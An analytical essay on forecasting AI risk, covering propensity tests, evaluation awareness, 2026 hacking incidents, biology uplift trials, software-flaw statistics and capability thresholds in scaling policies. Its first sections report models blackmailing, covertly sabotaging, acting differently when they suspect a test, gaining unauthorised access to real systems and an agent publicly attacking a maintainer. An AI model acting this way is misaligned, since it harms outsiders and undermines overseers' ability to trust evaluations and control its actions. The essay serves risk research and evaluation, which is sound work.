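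The strategic features explained the models' behaviour about as well as the other features did, and their influence did not change with capability. But more capable models tended to react more strongly when their goal conflicted with what people wanted, though individual models varied a lot. A forecaster who assumed that the models misbehaved only when it served a goal would have missed much of what drove their behaviour.

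In the first versions of these tests, Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour, so they had to modify the tests to produce some. This risks what they call circular analysis. Suppose a team tries 20 wordings of a scenario that includes a threat to the model, with 20 runs each, and the true rate of misbehaviour is 5 percent for every wording. There is a 79 percent chance that at least one wording will produce three or more cases, an apparent rate of at least 15 percent. If the team picks that wording and removes the threat, the rate will probably drop back towards 5 percent even if the threat never mattered. The researchers reduced this problem by testing their modifications on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. They focused on how the rate changes between conditions, which helps identify causes but doesn't give an absolute rate for real use.

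### From small tests to deployment

Even a realistic test includes far fewer requests than a model receives in deployment. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast behaviour that is too rare to appear in the test. For each test request, they measure the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This probability may be well above zero even if the model's actual answer was harmless. They then estimate how p for the riskiest request grows as the number of requests increases, assuming that −ln p for that request shrinks by a constant proportion with each tenfold increase.

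For example, suppose that p is 0.1 percent for the riskiest request in 100 and 1 percent for the riskiest in 1,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in requests, it reaches 3.1 and then 2.0, so the forecast is about 5 percent for the riskiest request in 10,000 and 13 percent for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of requests. When they used 900 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information to predict the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Of all their forecasts of the riskiest misuse request, 72 percent were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

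They also used the method to forecast misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down, under up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most needed.

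This is impressive for behaviour that the test never showed, but an error of a factor of ten means that if the forecast is 1 percent, the true rate could easily be 0.1 or 10 percent. A model's choice between two written options may also differ from what it does with real tools. The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, so it can extrapolate from 1,000 ordinary office tasks to a million, but not from a fictional company with a blackmail plot to a real company. Jones and colleagues add that deliberate searches for bad behaviour can find cases too rare to arise in practice, while missing others.

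### When the model suspects a test

Any such inference is weaker if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increases when researchers remove a model's awareness of being tested, and decreases when they add it. Lynch and colleagues describe an experiment on the original blackmail scenario in which suppressing the internal signs of this awareness raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0 to about 7 percent. Changing a model's internal activity may have side effects, so 7 percent may not be the rate in a real company, but the increase is still a strong reason not to trust the 0 percent result.

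Researchers can discard transcripts in which the model mentions a test, but this misses cases in which the model recognizes a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions.

Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of tests, and a developer sees no misbehaviour in 1,000 of them. The model would have failed to recognise only about 200 of those tests. Those 200 are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to 1.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the full 1,000.

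That calculation discards too much if the model would have behaved the same anyway. A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion, and Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. Developers need to measure the effect of the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic reported how often awareness influenced Mythos 5.2's choices but not whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity had linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Repeating the audits with the awareness suppressed, as in the experiment on Sonnet 4.5, would help show its effect.

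Test awareness doesn't always make a model look safer, because a model may be more likely to harm people it takes to be simulated. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs in which it mentioned a possible test and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. These samples are too small to show an effect in either direction.

### Incidents outside the intended test environment

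In 2026, several models acted against real people or systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran with internet access on and Mythos 5's usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The most severe was an attempted attack on people uninvolved in the exercise, though AISI (2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm.

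Forkast counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across the seven models that AISI tested. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. On these figures, Mythos 5 acted outside its instructions in 21 percent of its runs, while the other six models together did so in one of 79. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* attributes most of the behaviour to Mythos 5, but its headline makes a claim about AI agents in general.

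Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems sensible, since an agent that uses faulty reasoning to conclude in a test that nobody is real could make the same mistake in deployment.

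Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic missed one case in its first search. It found no others as serious in a wider search of about 481 million transcripts.

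These incidents show that models sometimes take such actions against real targets. They also show that the circumstances can arise by accident, which no contrived scenario could establish. But dividing 4 by 481 million would not give the models' propensity to act this way, because the models had no similar opportunity in most of those transcripts. AISI's 21 percent figure does not apply to office work either, because the model was carrying out a hacking task without its usual safeguards.

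Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer. Lynch and colleagues mention an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code, apparently to make the maintainer reconsider. Nobody had designed that situation to provoke the agent. However, a forecaster would need to know how many agents had their code rejected and did not attack the maintainer.

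AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. It tightened its controls on internet access and introduced real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These measures give a model fewer opportunities to harm outsiders and make an attempt less likely to succeed, but they don't change its propensity to try. They don't protect a company that gives the same model open internet access without monitoring.

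## What people could do with a model's help

The danger from people who use a model depends on how much it helps them, whether they want to attack, and how much damage they do before somebody stops them. Biology and cybersecurity provide evidence about different factors. Researchers have run controlled trials of how much AI helps novices with biology, but there are hardly any biological attacks to count. In cybersecurity, attackers start exploiting hundreds of software flaws every year, so researchers can count outcomes.

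### Trials with novices

An uplift trial compares people who can use a model with similar people who have only the internet. The largest one in a laboratory ran in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants had an equipped laboratory and safety training, but no teacher or instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

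Four people with AI and five without it completed all three core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant when everyone was counted. Growing cells came closest to significance, with 69 percent succeeding with AI and 55 percent without. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps in the procedures. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison, but it suggests a modest benefit.

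AI helped much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and most of them did a single longer task, either with AI or without it. The models were about as old as the ones Active Site used and included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

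Access to these models raised accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats that description. But 4.16 is the odds ratio, and accuracy rose only about 3.4-fold. On one virology test, novices with AI scored 28 percent and experts without it scored 22 percent, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

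Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. That conclusion seems too strong, because the participants were answering test questions, and a filter that lets those through might still stop somebody who asks for help with a weapon.

In developers' trials, participants usually write a plan for an attack, which nobody carries out. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial in which 527 participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Those in the biology part had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject. Some participants used an unreleased model and others only public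 tools such as search engines. Experts rated the plans without knowing who had used the model.

To count as material uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the rating scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote new plans with the model and when they used it to revise old ones. The model met this standard only for radiological attacks, and it no longer did so after Amazon added safety training and filters.

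In biology, experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in 19 percent of cases, yet the model gave no material uplift. So a model can give expert-level instructions without producing plans much better than people can write with a search engine. A model can also give some uplift and still fail the test for material uplift, for example by greatly helping people start a plan but not helping with existing plans. This is realistic because the two effects were statistically significant and opposite in at least one of the four fields.

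Anthropic ran a similar trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using Claude models without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Those written with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those written with the internet alone, but every participant made critical errors. If all the plans would have failed, the chance of success was zero with or without the model, so the ratio of scores is weak evidence of how much the model raises the chance of success. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points for the Opus 4 score, so the ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0, even if the control score is treated as exact. This range includes 2.8, the threshold Anthropic had set for stronger protections.

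### Why paper and laboratory results disagree

The main results of the trials that reported scores are far apart:

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core laboratory tasks completed (Hong and colleagues) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Accuracy on computer-based tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | over 17% | about 5% | about 3.4 |
| Score for a written plan, Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 63% ± 13 | 25% | 2.53 |
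| Score for a written plan, Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 42% ± 11 | 25% | 1.70 |

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text, such as keeping cells free of contamination and seeing whether they are healthy. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

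Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory than on a test, because one wrong material can ruin days of work. The models in the Active Site trial often gave wrong advice on assembling DNA, so although people with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, they were no more likely to request the right ones.

Another explanation is that novices don't use models well. Experts who know the technical terms write the benchmark questions, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a bad answer. On one of Zhang and colleagues' molecular biology tests, the best model alone scored 49 percent and novices with AI scored 25 percent. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. However, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing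 cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

Time may matter too, since someone with a search engine may know much less than an AI user after an hour but nearly as much after eight weeks. Zhang and colleagues' one exception fits this idea. For a long virology task, they gave everyone the most relevant scientific paper, and people without AI scored 58 percent while those with it scored 53 percent. If much of AI's advantage on paper comes from finding the right source quickly, it would shrink for an attacker who has months to search. This evidence is weak, though, because they accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

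Before the laboratory result was known, biologists and superforecasters predicted on average that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both how well novices would do without AI and how much AI would help. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat after seeing the result. Lowering them seems right, since most of the earlier evidence had come from benchmarks.

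### What a null result leaves open

The Active Site trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Far fewer of the internet group finished than the roughly 19 percent Hong and colleagues had planned for, which made the trial much less sensitive. It had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

The result is still evidence against a very large effect. A standard calculation from the counts puts the difference between the groups between 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group and 7 in favour of the AI group. This range excludes the 15-point advantage the forecasters expected. At least for these people, tasks and models, it also excludes the 10-point rise that Righetti assumes, in the higher-risk scenario, in the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a virus.

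Real attackers would face some harder conditions than the participants did, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the tasks into a complete project. But attackers could also have more time and help. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or about a month of full-time work, and could not study at home or ask other people for help. Righetti estimates that people who put in at least six months of effort account for 85 percent of the chances of success in the laboratory. AI might help such people more, because it could keep them from giving up, or less, because they have time to learn without it.

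The Active Site result also applies only to models from mid-2025. Companies released four new leading models during the trial, and some participants got access to two of them partway through. Results can differ even between models of the same generation. In Anthropic's planning trial, the improvement over internet access alone was 38 percentage points with Opus 4 and 17 with Sonnet 4. The Active Site result could not contradict Anthropic's 2026 decision to treat Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with a basic technical background, because nobody in that trial had used a model that strong.

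A newer model's higher benchmark score also doesn't show that a new trial would find a large effect. Better answers may add little if people struggle mostly with the hands-on work, but they could add a lot if wrong advice was the main obstacle. Only another trial can distinguish these possibilities, but Anthropic did not repeat its planning trial for Opus 4.6. It reserves such trials for weaker models that might qualify for lighter protections. That is a sensible way to decide on safeguards, since the strongest models get the stronger protections anyway, but it means the trials give no direct estimate of how much the strongest models help.

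METR proposes running a laboratory trial about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark, and adding another model to such a trial costs little once the participants are there. The proposal makes sense for models that a company can withdraw or restrict if the results are bad, but a trial would come too late for a model whose weights are already public.

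### Who would try a biological attack

A large uplift does not necessarily raise the risk of an attack proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the Active Site trial with only a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

Righetti's model covers individuals and very small groups. For intent, Righetti assumes that among biology PhDs with laboratory experience who could engineer a dangerous virus, about 0.3 in a million would put at least a month of effort into doing so in a given year. Among capable people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, the assumed rate is 0.03 in a million, or 0.06 if AI can coach them through the work and the planning. The highest of these rates is about 1/200 of the US homicide rate.

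Dividing Righetti's yearly chances of an epidemic by the estimated 20 percent chance that an attack spreads implies about one serious attempt every 130 years without such AI and one every 19 years with it. The number of people able to make such an attempt rises elevenfold, but attempts rise only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people come from groups in which Righetti expects a smaller share to try.

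These assumptions also affect whose uplift matters most. Righetti estimates that about 20 percent of 150,000 biology PhDs and about 1 percent of 20 million people with bachelor's degrees could do the laboratory work without AI coaching. If AI made everyone 1.4 times as likely to succeed, as in Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate, another 12,000 PhDs and 80,000 graduates could do it. At the lower rates of intent, and ignoring obstacles outside the laboratory, the PhDs would make 0.0036 extra attempts a year and the graduates 0.0024. So a modest uplift could matter more among the PhDs, even though they are a far smaller group.

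A large uplift for novices would reverse this. If the share of graduates who could do the work rose from 1 to 11 percent, 2 million more graduates could do it, and at the higher rate of intent they would make 0.12 extra attempts a year. Trials with novices are therefore a good way to look for the most dangerous change, but a null result should not reassure us much about specialists. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that even users with basic university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. METR's post calls for pilot studies of expert uplift, but acknowledges that experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

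The estimates of how many people intend an attack are the weakest part of these calculations. One database that Righetti uses has 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Only 48 involved an individual seeking a biological agent, and 10 of those succeeded in getting one. Failed attempts are easier to miss, so the true number of attempts is probably higher and the success rate lower. Monitoring AI users doesn't help much either, because attackers are so rare. At a rate of 0.3 in a million, the 50,000 people with access to Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms would have included 0.015 would-be attackers on average, so finding none would not show whether the true rate was 0.3 in a million or a tenth of that.

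Almost all the experts Righetti interviewed thought that very few people want to start an epidemic. Most terrorists seek attention for a cause, and bombs are easier to make. A contagious disease would also kill their own supporters. But some doomsday cults and other extremists might want to kill indiscriminately, and a person acting alone has fewer allies to protect. An attack could also appeal to someone because nobody had done it before.

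The hardest question is how much a lack of ability explains the rarity of past attempts. Some terrorists reportedly avoided infectious pathogens because these are so hard to use. If that was a common reason, AI would increase the number of people who want to try as well as the number who could succeed. Multiplying the new number of capable people by the old rate of intent would then underestimate the risk. Righetti partly allows for this by doubling the rate for people without PhDs. That seems a reasonable guess, but the historical record is not enough to tell whether the rate would double, stay the same or rise tenfold.

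### Severity and the chance of exploitation

Cybersecurity has far more attacks to learn from. Security researchers and companies record software flaws in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and each entry is known as a CVE. Two scoring systems help people decide which flaws to fix first.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of security flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether they need an account first, and how much data they could steal, alter or make unavailable. The score is close to a capability claim because it describes what an attacker could do with the flaw and doesn't include the chance that anyone will do it.

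The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw somewhere in the world within the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes new estimates every day from a statistical model trained on records of past exploitation.

A more severe software flaw can be less likely to be exploited. A flaw in a program that few people use might score 9.8 out of 10 for severity but have a 0.1 percent chance of exploitation, while one in a popular firewall might score 6.5 and have a 60 percent chance. A company that runs both and fixes the more severe flaw first might leave itself open to the more likely attack.

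EPSS scores are easy to check. If they are accurate, attackers should exploit about 10 of every 100 flaws that score 10 percent. Adding up the scores gives the expected number of exploited flaws, even if attacks on different flaws are related. For 10,000 flaws that each score 0.5 percent, the expected number is 50.

A high EPSS score does not measure the probability that a particular company will suffer harm, because the company might not run the vulnerable software, might already have installed the fix, or might stop the attack before it causes damage.

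### A constant share of a growing total

Cisco Talos, a security research group, counted 48,196 CVEs in 2025. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported FIRST's forecast of roughly 66,000 for 2026, but the total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Clubic reported that the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, and that the share of CVEs exploited stayed near 1.4 percent.

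If the share of flaws that attackers exploit stays the same while the total doubles, they exploit twice as many flaws. At 1.4 percent, they would exploit about 675 of 48,196 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000.

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4 percent of the flaws recorded in that period, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier, which implies a total of about 35,000 recorded flaws in the first half of 2026. If half of the 2025 total came in the first half of that year, recorded flaws rose by about 47 percent while newly exploited ones rose by only about 8 percent, from roughly 460 to 495.

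But if the share was still 1.4 percent in mid-November, about 900 more flaws would have been newly exploited in the four and a half months after June. That is 200 a month, compared with about 80 a month before. This estimate is rough because it uses a rounded share and assumes that the counting method stayed the same. Still, it shows that the share can stay constant while the monthly number of newly exploited flaws more than doubles.

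The share of flaws that are exploited also depends on how it is calculated. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, equal to 1.8 percent of the CVEs recorded that year. Fewer than half of the 884 had 2025 identifiers, and the rest were mostly older flaws. Only about 1 percent of the flaws from 2025 were exploited by the end of that year. Both figures are correct, but comparing the 1 percent with the 1.4 percent for 2026 would wrongly suggest an increase.

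The number of exploited flaws also doesn't measure harm. One flaw in a widely used email server may affect thousands of companies, while 50 flaws in obscure programs may affect hardly anyone. The number can also rise because companies record more flaws. VulnCheck links much of the growth since 2024 to companies that began recording many more exploited flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a popular system for building websites. Estimating harm would require knowing how many victims there were and how much each one lost.

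A falling share of exploited flaws can be as misleading as a constant one. If defenders use AI to find and record 50,000 minor flaws that no attacker would have used, the share falls by half but nobody is safer. Finding and fixing a flaw that attackers would have used does prevent an attack, but a prevented attack can't appear in a list of exploited flaws.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.2 percent. The "just" in the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* makes the finding sound more comforting than it is, because the figure covers only flaws that somebody has reported and credited to AI. If a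 criminal uses AI to find a flaw and keeps it secret, the flaw won't appear on the list until somebody notices the attack, and even then it may not be listed as an AI discovery.

### Epoch's review of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap forward in hacking ability. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

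In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished between finding a flaw and exploiting it, which means working out how to use it, for example to run code on somebody else's computer. Epoch combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, mostly tests of exploitation, into a single scale. On that scale, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

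This is good evidence of a jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but the benchmarks leave out much of a real attack. One of the benchmarks that contributed most to the result gives the model a description of the flaw and switches off standard protections, while another leaves them on. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the journalist Quinn notes that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

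Epoch had no sufficiently hard benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at what organisations reported. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so organisations may have searched harder as well as found more flaws for the same effort. The May figure is 3.6 times the 2025 average, and organisations might have reached it with an older model by searching 3.6 times as hard.

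Some evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws. A startup called AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than those tools. But curl is an unusually hard case, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite security researchers.

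Epoch concludes that the gain in finding flaws is unclear, and that the model's main advantages there may be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. These advantages could still let a company fix many more flaws with the same staff, even if the tool found no more than before. For example, if a tool raises 1,000 alarms and 100 are real, a reviewer has to check ten alarms for each real flaw. If it raises only 125 alarms for the same 100 real flaws, the reviewer checks about one. Researchers could measure the gain in finding flaws directly by giving an old and a new model the same code and the same budget.

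Getting better at exploiting flaws may be enough for attackers, because they can take a flaw already in the public catalogue and exploit it before their targets install the fix.

Epoch also discusses sceptics who argued that GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview and that its launch had not caused a catastrophe. Even if the models had been equally capable, a few weeks without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of safety, because it takes time for attackers to learn what a model can do and for victims to notice an attack.

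### Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity

Many people want to attack computer systems, because it can pay well and they can do it from another country. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip notes that the International AI Safety Report 2026 includes cases of state-level attackers already using AI for partly autonomous attacks. A forecaster therefore has more reason to expect that somebody will try to use a new hacking capability than a new biological one. The main uncertainty is how much the hacking capability adds to what attackers can already do.

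Many criminals who use ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, are already skilled. VulnCheck found that 56 percent of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware were first discovered because attackers were already exploiting them. In January 2026, about a third of those flaws still had no public or commercial exploit code, so the criminals must have written their own or got it privately. AI might save such groups time and money, but it could make a bigger difference to criminals who currently can't write exploits.

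Attackers also leave most of their opportunities unused. People published exploit code for more than a fifth of the flaws recorded in 2025, about 10,500, but attackers exploited only about 1 percent of that year's flaws. Much of the AI-written code did not work, which explains part of the gap. But attackers need only a few flaws that affect many valuable targets, and each attack takes time and carries some risk of arrest. If these limits matter more than a shortage of flaws, doubling the number of flaws would lead to far fewer than twice as many attacks.

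The figures for the first half of 2026 fit this explanation. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in the same period of 2025 and 196 in 2024, even though the total had grown sharply. However, Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations from April, so these figures are weak evidence of what would happen if criminals had a model that good. If the later surge in exploited flaws was real, the limits on attackers may already have loosened.

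Defenders can use the same abilities, and they have one big advantage because a software maker that finds a flaw can fix it for every customer who installs the update. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, reported that leading models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. Anthropic considers defences against biological weapons harder to build, and says an attack might come with little warning. The same increase in attackers' ability could therefore be easier to offset in cybersecurity than in biology.

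But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, and only 126 of them had become published CVEs. Some of the rest may be duplicates or false alarms, and companies sometimes fix flaws without publishing them, so it is unclear how many remain unfixed. Epoch expects that if models this capable become widely available, companies will have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. A company that takes three months to fix a flaw gains little from finding it first if criminals get an equally good model after two months.

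## Capability thresholds and precaution in scaling policies

A developer has to decide how to protect a new model before anyone knows who will try to misuse it. Most scaling policies handle this with if-then rules. If a model reaches a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place before training it further or releasing it.

One rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies if a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic must then filter requests and answers, give exemptions only to trusted users, keep looking for ways around the filters, and protect the model's weights from theft.

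The company can apply this rule without estimating the probability of an attack, but whoever sets the threshold should consider that probability. Otherwise the rule may require expensive protection against a negligible risk, or allow a serious one.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compare capability thresholds with direct limits on risk. A capability threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a virus. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a successful attack by more than 0.01 percentage points.

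Older industries often use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per hour of flight. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For risks between two such limits, many industries require operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

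Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they concern harm itself. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology might accept a hundred times more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Measuring both risks in expected deaths or dollars would make the difference obvious. Setting a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

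The main drawback of risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably, partly because companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers. The thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to estimate the risk at each stage of an attack, so that no one person controls the total. This would help, as long as each person estimated the chance of success for attackers who had completed the earlier stages.

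AI companies can't simply copy an existing risk limit, because these limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the maximum acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries.

Koessler and colleagues propose that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable. It would then model how a capability could lead to harm and work out the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit.

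The earlier formula for expected successes shows how this could work. The number of successful attacks that a model adds each year is the number of attempts, times the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, times the increase in their chance of success. Suppose a company accepts at most 0.01 extra successes a year. The largest increase in an attacker's chance of success that it can allow is then:

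| Largest acceptable increase in the chance of success | 0.1 attempts a year | 10 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|
| No filters | 10 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Filters that stop 90 percent of attackers | No limit | 1 percentage point |

If attackers make 10 attempts a year, the company needs filters once its model raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and better filters once the increase passes 1 point. If they make only one attempt every ten years, it needs no filters until the increase reaches 10 points. The right capability threshold therefore depends on the number of attempts, which is often the least certain number in the calculation.

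Because of this uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform decisions but not settle them. Rough estimates are still useful for setting capability thresholds, since they can show that a threshold is a hundred times too strict or too lax, even if they can't show that it is off by a factor of two.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies seemed to focus mostly on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not on how likely that harm was. They warned that this could make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may improve its defences. It could also make them too lax if a company identified a pathway to harm but never asked how many people were likely to follow it.

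### What the current thresholds assert

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is a plain capability claim about what a model can help people do. The threshold for sabotage by an AI system is weaker. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough that it is "plausible" they "could" carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. A model can meet this threshold even if nobody knows whether it has the ability or would use it.

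A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also treats the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. This second condition is partly a forecast of progress, not of harm.

The probability of harm becomes relevant only after a model has crossed a threshold. For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing its weights. Crossing the threshold therefore means that the developer should show that the model hasn't made an attack much more likely, not that an attack is likely. Anthropic doesn't specify how large an increase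 would count as significant.

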